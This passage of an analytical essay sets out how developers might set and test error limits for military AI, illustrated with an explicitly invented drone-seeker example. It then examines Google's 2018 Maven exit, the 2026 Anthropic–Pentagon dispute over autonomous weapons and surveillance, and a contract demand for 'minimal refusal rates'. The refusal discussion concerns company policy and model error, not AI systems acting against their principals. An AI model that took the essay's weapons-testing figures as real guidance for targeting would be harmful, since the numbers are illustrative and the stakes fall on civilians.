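A fixed failure rate is the simplest threshold and would be hard for a company under pressure to reinterpret, but the figure can be arbitrary. King and colleagues cite the campaigner Richard Moyes, who suspected that governments and manufacturers chose 1 percent because it was the lowest rate they could reach in tests. The strongest objection is that a failure rate does not limit harm unless something also limits how often people use the system, and use can grow quickly. Maven's daily output of targets reportedly grew fivefold.

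A developer could instead require the system to do no worse than the method it would replace. This avoids rejecting an imperfect machine in favour of a worse human crew. But often nobody has measured how reliable the present method is. A faster system can also do more harm even if it is more accurate. Suppose an army's staff choose 20 targets a day and get 5 percent wrong, which is one mistake a day. A program that chooses 200 a day and gets 3 percent wrong makes six mistakes a day.

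The most complete method is to weigh expected harm. The developer multiplies the chance of each error by the damage it would do and by the number of uses, then compares the total with the harm that would occur without the system. This accounts for how often the system is used and how severe its errors are, and it counts the soldiers who would die because a useful system never reached them. But the result depends on forecasts, which usually come from people who want the system. Doubling their estimate of the lives it will save doubles the number of deaths it is allowed to cause. The method also lets an army offset the deaths of bystanders against the lives of its own soldiers.

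The three methods work better together. For errors that kill outsiders, the developer can require that the yearly total be no higher than under the present method, which accounts for how often the system is used. For errors that only waste the army's equipment, the army can weigh the costs and benefits. The developer can then write down both limits as fixed error rates before anyone runs a test.

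### A procedure

The following procedure draws on the limits for mines and cluster munitions, the Pentagon's safety matrix and the statistics of testing. No single source proposes it in this form.

1. **Define the use and the tested conditions.** State what the system will do, who will operate it, and in what terrain, weather and jamming.
2. **List the failures by severity.** Include those that harm bystanders as well as those that harm the mission.
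3. **Set a maximum rate for each failure.** Record where each figure came from and how many uses a year it assumes.
4. **Test independently.** Fix the number of trials beforehand, and pass the system only if the confidence bound, not just the measured rate, is below every limit.
5. **State what ends the approval.** Name the changes and field results that would require a new test.

Suppliers can abuse the list of failures by defining the serious ones narrowly. Some makers of cluster munitions count only "dangerous" duds, meaning those with armed fuses. Norwegian People's Aid gives an example in which 350 of 5,000 bomblets fail to explode in a test and 35 of those are armed. The failure rate is 7 percent, but the "dangerous dud rate" is 0.7 percent. Norwegian researchers checked whether unarmed duds were harmless by tumbling them in a cement mixer for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling.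 About 19 percent of the M85 bomblets exploded, according to King and colleagues. A developer who calls a failure minor should have evidence from similar tests.

### A worked example

Suppose an army wants a seeker for a strike drone. A pilot chooses a military vehicle as the target. Jamming then cuts the radio link, and the seeker steers the drone for the last 20 seconds of flight. If the seeker loses track of the vehicle, it should crash the drone in open ground. All the figures in this example are invented.

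The army's present drones keep flying straight when the link fails. They make 1,200 attacks a year, and six of these, or 0.5 percent, hit civilians or friendly troops. The army plans to make 2,000 attacks a year with the seeker, so the developer limits such hits to 0.3 percent of attacks, which is no more than six a year. The army has enough clearance teams for 40 unexploded warheads a year, or 2 percent of the planned attacks, and would still find the seeker worth buying if it wasted 30 percent of the drones.

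The testers would need 998 flights without a wrong hit to show directly that the rate of wrong hits is below 0.3 percent. But most wrong hits should happen when the seeker switches to another vehicle, and the army reports that another vehicle is in view in only one attack in ten. If wrong hits happen only then, a rate of 3 percent in those attacks equals 0.3 percent overall. The testers can therefore put a second vehicle in view on every flight and check that the rate is below 3 percent. According to King and colleagues' table of sample sizes, 208 flights are enough for this if no more than two end in a wrong hit. The testers use a different scene for each flight. They also fly some extra trials near houses and people on foot to check that wrong hits are rare without a second vehicle.

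| Failure | Limit per attack | Needed to pass | Result by day | Result at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits civilians or friendly troops | 0.3% | At most 2 wrong hits in 208 flights | 1 | 5 |
| Warhead lands unexploded | 2% | No failures in 149 drops on soft ground | 0 | Not affected by darkness |
| Loses the vehicle and crashes in open ground | 30% | At most 51 crashes in the same 208 flights | 44 | 49 |

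The seeker passes by day but not at night. It made five wrong hits in 208 night flights, or 2.4 percent. That is below the 3 percent limit, but a seeker with a true rate of exactly 3 percent would do at least that well about four times in ten. The developer agrees to supply the seeker for daytime use and declines to supply it for night use until a better version passes.

The approval ends if any of these things happens:

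- The developer changes the seeker's software.
- Other vehicles are in view in more than one attack in ten.
- The seeker hits civilians or friendly troops twice in its first 100 attacks. At a rate of 0.3 percent, that would happen by chance only about one time in 27.
- The army stops filming the attacks with a second drone.

The condition about other vehicles matters most. If the fighting moved into a town where another vehicle was always in view, the same seeker could hit the wrong target up to 60 times a year and still be within the 3 percent the test allowed. The filming condition stops an army from keeping its approval by not looking for mistakes. Failing to look has been a problem with other weapons too. *Out of Balance* (2011), a report by the campaign group Article 36, found that Britain had failed to gather relevant field data on the failure rates of cluster munitions, while its officials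 dismissed other people's data as unproven.

Many people would consider six wrong hits a year too many, even if the current drones cause as many. A developer could set the limit at one a year, but the testers would then need 598 flights without a wrong hit. The procedure cannot determine how many deaths are acceptable, but it requires the developer and the army to state a number instead of just calling the system "reliable enough".

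### Options short of refusal

Supplying the seeker for daytime use only is one example of limited use, and the mine agreement contains another. An army may hand-lay mines that don't meet the self-destruction limits if it fences and marks the area, has soldiers watch it, and clears the mines before leaving. The fence protects civilians whether or not the mines work as designed. A developer could similarly restrict an unproven recogniser to a stretch of sea or desert that civilians cannot enter.

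A developer could also build a delay into its product. ARI wants the law to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. It argues that people understand almost nothing of a situation in less than three seconds and understand little more after about seven. Part of the evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, and a combat display may take longer to understand. ARI says five seconds is a minimum and does not guarantee proper oversight.

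In a staged release, the developer first supplies a few units and expands only if the results are good. This limits the damage from a common fault but reveals little about rare ones. If a hundred attacks produce no wrong hits, the developer can conclude only that the rate of wrong hits is probably below 3 percent, which is ten times the limit in the example. The developer therefore still needs the independent test before starting a staged release.

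Disclosing known defects takes the developer little effort and gives crews a chance to avoid them. The notice has to be specific, unlike the Patriot office's warning about "very long run times". For example, the developer could warn pilots that the seeker tends to switch from one vehicle to another when the two are within ten metres of each other and the sun is low, and advise them to choose another target.

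Finally, a contract could give the developer the right to withdraw a claim, such as a published success rate, if new results showed it was wrong. The army would then have to tell everyone relying on it. The system would keep running unless the army stopped it, so the developer could not interrupt an operation. Britain's handling of the M85 shows why such a right would be useful. After a 2005 trial found a failure rate of 2.3 percent, the Ministry of Defence combined it with the earlier 0.74 percent and reported 1.9 percent overall. Norway had promised a failure rate of no more than 1 percent in any climate and on any terrain. When its own M85s narrowly exceeded that limit in 2006, it published the result and extended a ban on using them.

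### How US law rewards a warning

An American contractor also has a financial reason to disclose defects. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia, and its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. Boyle's father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was useless under water because it opened outward, against the pressure. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) protects a contractor from such a suit over the design of military equipment if it meets three conditions:

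- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that without the duty to warn, the protection would create "some incentive for the manufacturer to withhold knowledge of risks", because the manufacturer might lose the contract by disclosing them and could not be sued for keeping quiet.

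The duty covers only the dangers a supplier knows about. The majority thought it unwise to expose a contractor to liability unless it found every defect. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the contractor would be protected even from liability for a blatant defect, as long as it had missed the defect. The rule therefore gives a developer a reason to report faults but not to look for them. A company that has never tested its target-selection model has few known dangers to report. An independent test would remove the advantage of not knowing, because the developer and the government would both learn the results.

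The protection may not cover frontier models at all. The 1988 opinion gives the example of an official who orders helicopters from stock by model number. In that case the government has not chosen the hatch's design, so it has no particular interest in defending it. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated this point in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, a case about a contractor whose worker had bombed an American base in Afghanistan. By six votes to three, the justices read the 1988 ruling as protecting a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing the suit is about.

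A general-purpose model resembles the helicopter from stock, and an "any lawful use" term specifies almost nothing about how the model should behave. It is uncertain how courts will treat AI models, but a developer might be open to a suit even after a full warning, although the injured person would still have to prove fault. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expects contractors to reconsider their prices and the risks they take. The 1988 majority had predicted that contractors facing such suits would either charge more or decline the work, so fear of liability could lead even companies with no policy on autonomous weapons to refuse.

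### When the customer's data are secret

The seeker's developer relied on the army's statement that another vehicle is in view in one attack in ten. If the real figure were three in ten, a seeker that passed the same test could hit the wrong target up to 18 times a year instead of six. The army may not want to share the records behind its figure, because they reveal where and how it fights.

The developer can partly solve this problem by making the approval conditional. It states that the result holds only while other vehicles are in view in no more than one attack in ten. A tester with a security clearance checks the army's records and reports only whether that condition is met. The same tester can run the seeker on secret footage and report only the number of failures of each type. Neither report reveals much about the army's plans.

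The tester also has to limit how many versions a developer may submit, because with enough attempts an inadequate one will probably pass by luck.

Results from the field are harder to obtain. Israel did not release the number of M85 shells it had fired into Lebanon, so King and colleagues searched for the remains of the shells, each of which had carried 49 bomblets, and compared them with the duds nearby. An AI recommendation leaves no debris, so outsiders cannot count how many targets a model selected.

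US law doesn't fill this gap, because the Boyle ruling requires the supplier to warn the government, not the reverse. A developer that wants to know whether its approval still holds must therefore negotiate for an outsider with security clearance to see the field results. If the army refuses, the developer can't tell when the approval has ended. It then has good reason to supply the model only for work in which the worst failure is tolerable, such as summarising reports that an analyst will check, and to decline requests to use it for choosing targets.

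## Whether one developer's refusal changes what is fielded

If a developer declines a contract, the contract may go to a competitor with a lower threshold, or with none. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised the company's concerns, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

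If the competitor's system is worse, refusing can do more harm than supplying. Suppose a careful developer's model would cause 100 mistaken attacks a year and a competitor's would cause 150. Refusing lowers the expected number only if the army is less than two-thirds likely to buy the competitor's model. If the two models are equally reliable, refusing lowers the expected number as long as there is some chance that the army buys neither. This calculation favors refusing, because it assumes that an army without either model makes no mistaken attacks.

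A developer may also refuse because it does not want to be responsible for the mistakes, even if another developer is willing to be. An engineer who won't approve an unsafe bridge is not wrong just because another engineer will. But most developers who refuse also hope to change what the army does, and Google's refusal in 2018 and Anthropic's in 2026 are evidence of how realistic that hope is.

### Google and Project Maven

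In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in drone video. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had faced a staff revolt, although the company insisted that the military used its technology only for non-offensive purposes, according to Fortune (2024). Google also barred itself from supplying AI for surveillance or technology meant mainly to injure people.

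The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. US forces used Maven in the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and Palantir built Maven's main software platform. Nobody can tell from the published accuracy figures whether Google's software would have been more reliable, because the early figure covered objects in general and the later one covered only tanks.

Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that Google dropped its ban in 2025, a year after OpenAI dropped a ban on "military and warfare" uses. Google's refusal had lasted about seven years. By July 2025 the company had a new Pentagon contract.

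### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic, unlike Google, was already deeply involved in defence work when it refused. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions. xAI received its contract even though an update had led its chatbot, Grok, to produce antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler" (Albon, 2025).

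By February 2026, Claude was the only model from the four companies available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The department therefore had no immediate substitute there.

The two sides had begun arguing over terms the previous autumn, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's memo of 9 January then made "any lawful use" the rule for every supplier.

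At the February meeting Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential.

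Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, arguing that frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. The same day Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

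The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, which different courts review, so the company filed two cases on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under a 2010 law, for the time being |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the designation under a 2018 law |
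| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upholds the 2018-law designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Appeals court, Washington | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The courts disagreed about the government's motive. Judge Lin in San Francisco concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. The majority in the D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential. But the department could choose another supplier whichever court was right.

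The full appeals court had not acted on the request when Morse wrote about it on 20 November. Anthropic therefore entered December barred from Pentagon contracts, even as a subcontractor, though the August ruling let civilian agencies buy from it. The government's behaviour did not always match its legal position. Lin cited April news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model offered for cyber defence.

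### What the military used instead

OpenAI signed an agreement for the military's classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The company says the agreement forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. By that account, OpenAI did not take on the work Anthropic had refused. But The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that the wording still allows any use the government considers legal. Both accounts could be accurate if the agreement forbids only what the law already forbids. The parties later renegotiated some of the restrictions, and the government has redacted the section headed "System Oversight".

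On 1 May the department announced further agreements for classified networks. DW lists seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. DefenseScoop (2026) counts eight. The department said it would deploy their products for "lawful operational use". Biddle found no oversight section in the documents released so far about Google and xAI, but the government had not yet produced their agreements for classified networks.

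The department also wanted models that seldom refuse. A contract document obtained by The Intercept defines OpenAI's military models as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording in a draft, and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. Even if the document was only a draft, it shows what the department asked for.

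A request to limit a model's refusals by contract is understandable, since a model that refuses a proper order has failed. But a contract that limited refusals without also limiting wrong answers would reward guessing. If a model is asked to identify a building from a blurred picture, declining may do less harm than guessing.

Replacing Claude took about seven months. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 6 October *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had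 planned to finish the replacement by the end of August.

Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both". These impressions are useful, but they do not measure how often each model is wrong. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That comparison is also weak, because the government platform lacked features such as the ability to build agents.

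Small companies gained too. In *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, Stone (2026) reported in April that generals and investors were calling start-ups such as EdgeRunner AI and Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees. Smack's chief executive said the military was asking for more demonstrations and ways to "move faster". These companies benefit from appearing to be in demand, and the interest may not lead to fielded systems. But if the military fields their products, it may depend on developers with far fewer people to test them.

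### What refusing achieved

| Possible effect | Google, 2018 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delays the refused use | Contradicted | Cannot tell |
| Informs the public | Cannot tell | Shown |
| Leads rivals to set limits | Cannot tell | Partly shown |
| Moves Congress to act | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Costs the developer influence | Shown | Shown |
| Deters others through punishment | Contradicted | Cannot tell |

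Google's departure did not interrupt Maven for long, since it was in use on a major raid the following year. Google might have improved the software faster than its successors did, but there is no way to check. Anthropic's refusal mainly disrupted the work it was willing to do, such as intelligence analysis. The refusal did not immediately end Claude's use in targeting, since US forces used the model in the attack on Iran that began two days later.

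No public record shows whether the refusal delayed a fully autonomous weapon. The department may have had no plan to put Claude in one that year. Such a weapon also doesn't need a frontier model. Biddle cites a New York Times report from August about fully autonomous drones that run machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. If smaller, specialised programs can control these weapons, a refusal by every frontier developer might not prevent their use.

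The clearest benefit of Anthropic's refusal is the information it made public. The lawsuits put on record that the company had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, and that a four-page memo contained the government's whole case for the San Francisco designation. They also revealed how the military checks new versions of Claude before using them. The refusal was not responsible for all the disclosures, since The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through its own Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

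The Google protest made the company explain what Maven was for, but "non-offensive" describes a use and gives no error rate.

OpenAI's announced limits cover both of the uses that Anthropic refused, and the timing suggests that Anthropic's refusal had some influence. OpenAI had signed a document about an expanded contract on 6 February, and the oversight section appears among the amendments dated 27 February, a day after Amodei's statement. But OpenAI may have wanted such limits anyway, and outsiders cannot judge how strict they are while the text is secret. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, yet Google still signed its classified agreement in May.

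The effect of Google's example on other developers is harder to trace. Palantir took the Maven work. OpenAI kept its ban on military use until 2024, but it might have had that ban without the protests at Google.

**Pressure on Congress.** Senator Kelly introduced a bill on certifying autonomous weapons about three months after Anthropic refused, and a Senate committee adopted much of it. The dispute probably helped draw attention to the subject. But the war with Iran had begun in the meantime, and the strike on the school in Minab had already led members of Congress to ask about AI in targeting. Either event could have led to the same bill without the refusal. None of the proposals appears to have become law, so even if the refusal influenced Congress, it has not yet changed what the Pentagon may field.

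A developer that refuses can lose its influence inside the programme. Google had no part in Maven's design while Palantir was making its platform the standard one. Anthropic lost a position from which it could have warned the military about faults. The 2025 contracts called for the four companies to supply "risk forecasting", including forecasts of the dangers of their own future models, according to a passage of Biddle's article republished by the AI Now Institute. OpenAI's February agreement allows it to post engineers to combat commands, where they may learn of failures that outsiders never hear about.

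But Anthropic may have had little influence to begin with. Lin found that the company could not see the military's prompts, change a model after the military deployed it, or enforce its usage policy by technical means. Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the Minab strike. A developer with so little information could do little to prevent a particular mistake by staying.

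Michael instead concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon should never again rely on a single model. Having several suppliers makes sense for a buyer, since one may fall behind or go out of business. It also means the next developer to refuse will have less bargaining power than Anthropic had in February.

**Punishment as a deterrent.** Google seems to have suffered no lasting penalty, since the Pentagon gave it a large contract seven years later. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to a Reuters story in Defense News. More than 100 corporate customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The government replied in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company was still speaking freely.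 Lin attributed this to the March injunction.

The punishment may also have frightened other companies. CCIA warned that the September ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply chain risk. Vincent reported in October that seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". These predictions are reasonable, but CCIA and the officials want the ruling overturned.

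The other suppliers' agreements are weak evidence that they feared being punished as Anthropic was. If Hegseth was right that those companies had never objected, they would probably have signed even if Anthropic had not been punished. Evidence of deterrence would have to come from a company that had planned to refuse but then agreed, and such a company has good reason not to disclose that.

If Lin was right about the motive, a developer could perhaps refuse in private and lose only the contract, but the punishment would discourage developers from explaining publicly what their models cannot do. Such an explanation was the most useful result of Anthropic's refusal. If the appeals court was right, the refusal alone was enough to bring consequences beyond the loss of the contract.

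### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be test results for Claude and its replacements on the same military tasks, with wrong answers and unnecessary refusals counted separately. The department may already have some of these results. According to evidence the government did not dispute, the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version of Claude with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. If the department also ran them on the replacements, it could compare the results without revealing the tasks.

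The comparison would need to be large. Suppose one model is wrong in 2 percent of cases and another in 3 percent, or 50 percent more often. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, testers would need about 3,800 cases for each model, or fewer if both tended to fail on the same cases. They could easily miss the difference if they relied on a few weeks of favourable comments from users.

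Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that proper testing usually takes much longer than the original contracts' schedules allowed. It would therefore also help to know when the tests took place. If Maven's users had the new models before testers had finished, the refusal led the military to field a system before anyone had shown it was reliable, even if it later proved better than Claude.

The unredacted agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX would show whether any rival accepted the uses that Anthropic refused. The dates on which senior officials approved autonomous weapons, and the software in each, would show whether the refusal delayed any of these weapons.

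Some details of testing must stay secret, but the Pentagon could reveal more than it has. General Jack Shanahan, the first head of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he used to discuss testing with reporters without giving away anything sensitive. He thought officials should at least have said whether they would work with the four companies to understand how each tests its models.
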